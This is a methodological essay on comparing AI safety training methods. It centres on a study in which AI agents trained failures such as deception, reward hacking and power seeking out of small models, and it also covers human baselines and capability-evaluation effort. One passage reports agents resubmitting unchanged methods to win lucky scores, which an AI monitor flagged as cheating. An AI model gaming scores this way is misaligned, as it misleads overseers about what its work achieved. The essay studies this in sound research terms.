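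### A second team and a frozen configuration

A second team can test how much of a result depends on the method's inventors. This team applies both the new method and the baseline, working from the written description with a fixed budget, no code and no contact with the inventors. If its gain is much smaller than the published one, the rest of the published gain came from something the description leaves out, such as a code detail or the inventors' skill. The second team may be less able, so the test is more convincing with several teams, or when the same team reproduces the baseline's published result.

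This test is stricter than the usual reproduction, which shows that a score is real but not that another person could have reached it from a description. In the training contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, for example, the organisers reproduced every record-setting entry themselves. Even with the code, reproduction can take work. Zhong and colleagues found that three of their 20 scientific benchmarks needed a training program that the original release lacked, two needed a new validation set, and another two needed changes to how the data were handled.

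A frozen configuration tests how well a method works on new failures without further tuning. A team develops the method on, say, flattery and jailbreaks, fixes every setting, and then applies it unchanged to deception, privacy violations and other failures that the team never used in development. The same rule has to apply to the baseline. Readers then don't need to know how long development took, because luck and settings that suit only the development failures should bring no advantage on the new ones. The test doesn't measure how well the method could work with some tuning.

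The number of new failures matters because the ranking may depend on which ones the team chooses. Omi and colleagues studied systems that learn from recorded data and drew random subsets from 57 datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 21% to 25% of the subsets with 10 to 15 datasets, and in about 10% of those with 25. A safety comparison over ten failures could be similarly unstable if the methods' scores are close.

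### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring effort in safety training. In it, AI agents tried to train ten failures out of small language models. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

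Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. For each of three to five benchmarks, the study calculated the share of the gap that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{untrained score}}.$$

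The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A method also scored zero if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, data and settings, without results. The system then locked the text so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. Preregistering each attempt in this way does not address selection between attempts, since an agent that registers 150 methods and reports the best one still benefits from luck.

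Held-out tests address that problem better. Each failure had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used these benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they treated them as validation data from then on. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

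These tests support the claim that the agents found methods that work beyond the benchmarks they optimised. However, the tests compare those methods only with no training, not with a well-tuned older method. Each failure also had a separate search and winning method, so the study does not show how well a single method, left unchanged, would work on failures that weren't used to develop it.

The search was also narrow for one that tried 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Many of them may therefore have been closer to configurations of one method than to separate methods.

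An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun, of a method that was already effective, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The study excluded all 39 attempts from its reported results. Exclusion can't remove the same kind of luck from honest attempts, because a small change to a method also gives it another chance at a lucky score.

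In a further experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, while published training recipes use hundreds of thousands or more. But the 2,400 examples are only the winning dataset, and the agent tested over 50 solutions to find it. The agent also optimised for the Petri score, so the score was no longer an independent test.

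### What the hours-to-match curve measures

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The study's team implemented every idea and trained it with three seeds, but the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

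This figure measures how long a search with feedback takes to beat the best of a few attempts without feedback. It does not show how fast the agents work compared with people. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans could not iterate.

The 6.4 hours are also elapsed time for a team of five, so the agents spent 32 agent-hours per failure. The researchers had at most 28 × 8 = 224 hours, which is also 32 per failure. The two sides had therefore used about the same working time when the agents pulled ahead, but the agents cost much less. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors for training, and the researchers received $150 an hour, so each failure cost about $130 for the agents and up to $4,800 for the researchers.

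Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents needed 8.6 hours on average for those four, which implies about three and a half hours for the other three. The 8.6-hour figure is more informative because the agents had little to beat on the other three.

Luck makes the curve cross the human line too early, because the curve follows the highest score so far and one lucky run can lift it over the line before any method is better. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' final result is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary between runs. If all methods were equally good and the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the best of 150 single runs would be 5.3 points too high, while the best of four human ideas, each averaged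 over three seeds, would be only 1.2 points too high. Rerunning each new leader with fresh seeds before recording a crossing would remove most of this advantage.

Researchers could learn more about people and agents from two other comparisons. The first is between one-shot human ideas and their closest match, the agents' first proposals, made before they had received any scores. The study's logs should already contain these proposals. Researchers could also let people iterate with the same scoring program and plot both groups' results against hours, compute and money. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from April 2026, the human researchers tuned their methods but had far less time than the agents.

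### Effort in tests for dangerous capabilities

In research on training methods, extra effort on one side of a comparison makes a method look better than it is. People who test models for dangerous capabilities worry instead about too little effort, which can make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail to complete a cyberattack only because the tester gave it poor tools or a badly formatted prompt, and a determined attacker would fix both.

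A careful tester improves the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on one set of tasks and keeps another set for the final measurement. If a run fails because the program cut off the instructions, the tester should repair the program and run the task again, even during the final test. If a run fails because the model misunderstands a technical concept and there is no obvious remedy, it should count as a failure. The tester then reports why each run failed and whether any easy way of raising the score remains untried.

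Such repairs are acceptable because the tester wants to know the most the model could do. A team that repaired its own safety method after seeing the final test would be inflating its result. Repairing the baseline in the same way would not hurt the team's credibility, since any error would count against the team's own claim.

The statement about untried improvements is also useful for training methods, because it addresses whether the effort was sufficient without needing a common unit to measure that effort. A team could declare that it knows of no easy way to improve its baseline, and others could check by trying. AI agents make this check fairly easy to run. If 12 hours of automated tuning raise the baseline by more than the gain claimed for the new method, the original comparison was too weak to support the claim. A failed attempt would be less conclusive, since the agent might have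 missed an improvement that an expert would find.

### Whether effort should count at all

Counts of hours or trials don't measure the value of an idea and should not be used to rank ideas. A researcher who understands why a model deceives its users might find a good method in a single run, after years of thought that appear in no log, while another does 500 runs on a poor idea. A developer may still want to know how many trials it will take to apply a method, and that number doesn't depend on how its inventor thought of it.

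The study of automated researchers tried to isolate what a human idea contributed. It started 30 runs from human researchers' proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. For these failures, the later search seems to have mattered more than the starting idea. But both groups of agents had read the same literature and could abandon a proposal that wasn't working, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems where nobody has published a promising approach.

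Others object that tuning effort is simply good engineering, since somebody has to find the right learning rate and users benefit from it. The evidence supports them on this point. OpenAI reports that some of the strongest results in its training contest came from careful tuning of existing components. The agents tested by Zhong and colleagues beat the best published result on all 20 scientific benchmarks, mainly with ordinary steps such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger network. On test data the agents could not see, the best of four agents for each benchmark improved the result by 1% to 64%, with a median of about 8%.

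The same result shows why tuning has to be reported. If half a day of routine work can improve a published model by 8%, a new method that beats the published figure by 5% may do so entirely because of similar work. The tuned model is still better, and a developer who wants only that model can use it, but it would be a mistake to credit the new idea for the improvement.

The second-place entry in AlgoPerf's latest results was named after AdEMAMix, an algorithm that adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW. The submitters had set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but training on the nine tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it never had much effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the entry was essentially a very well-tuned AdamW. A version in which the slow average did operate came twelfth out of 13. The careful tuning had produced a useful training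 program, but without an inspection of its settings, readers of the leaderboard would have credited the result to AdEMAMix.
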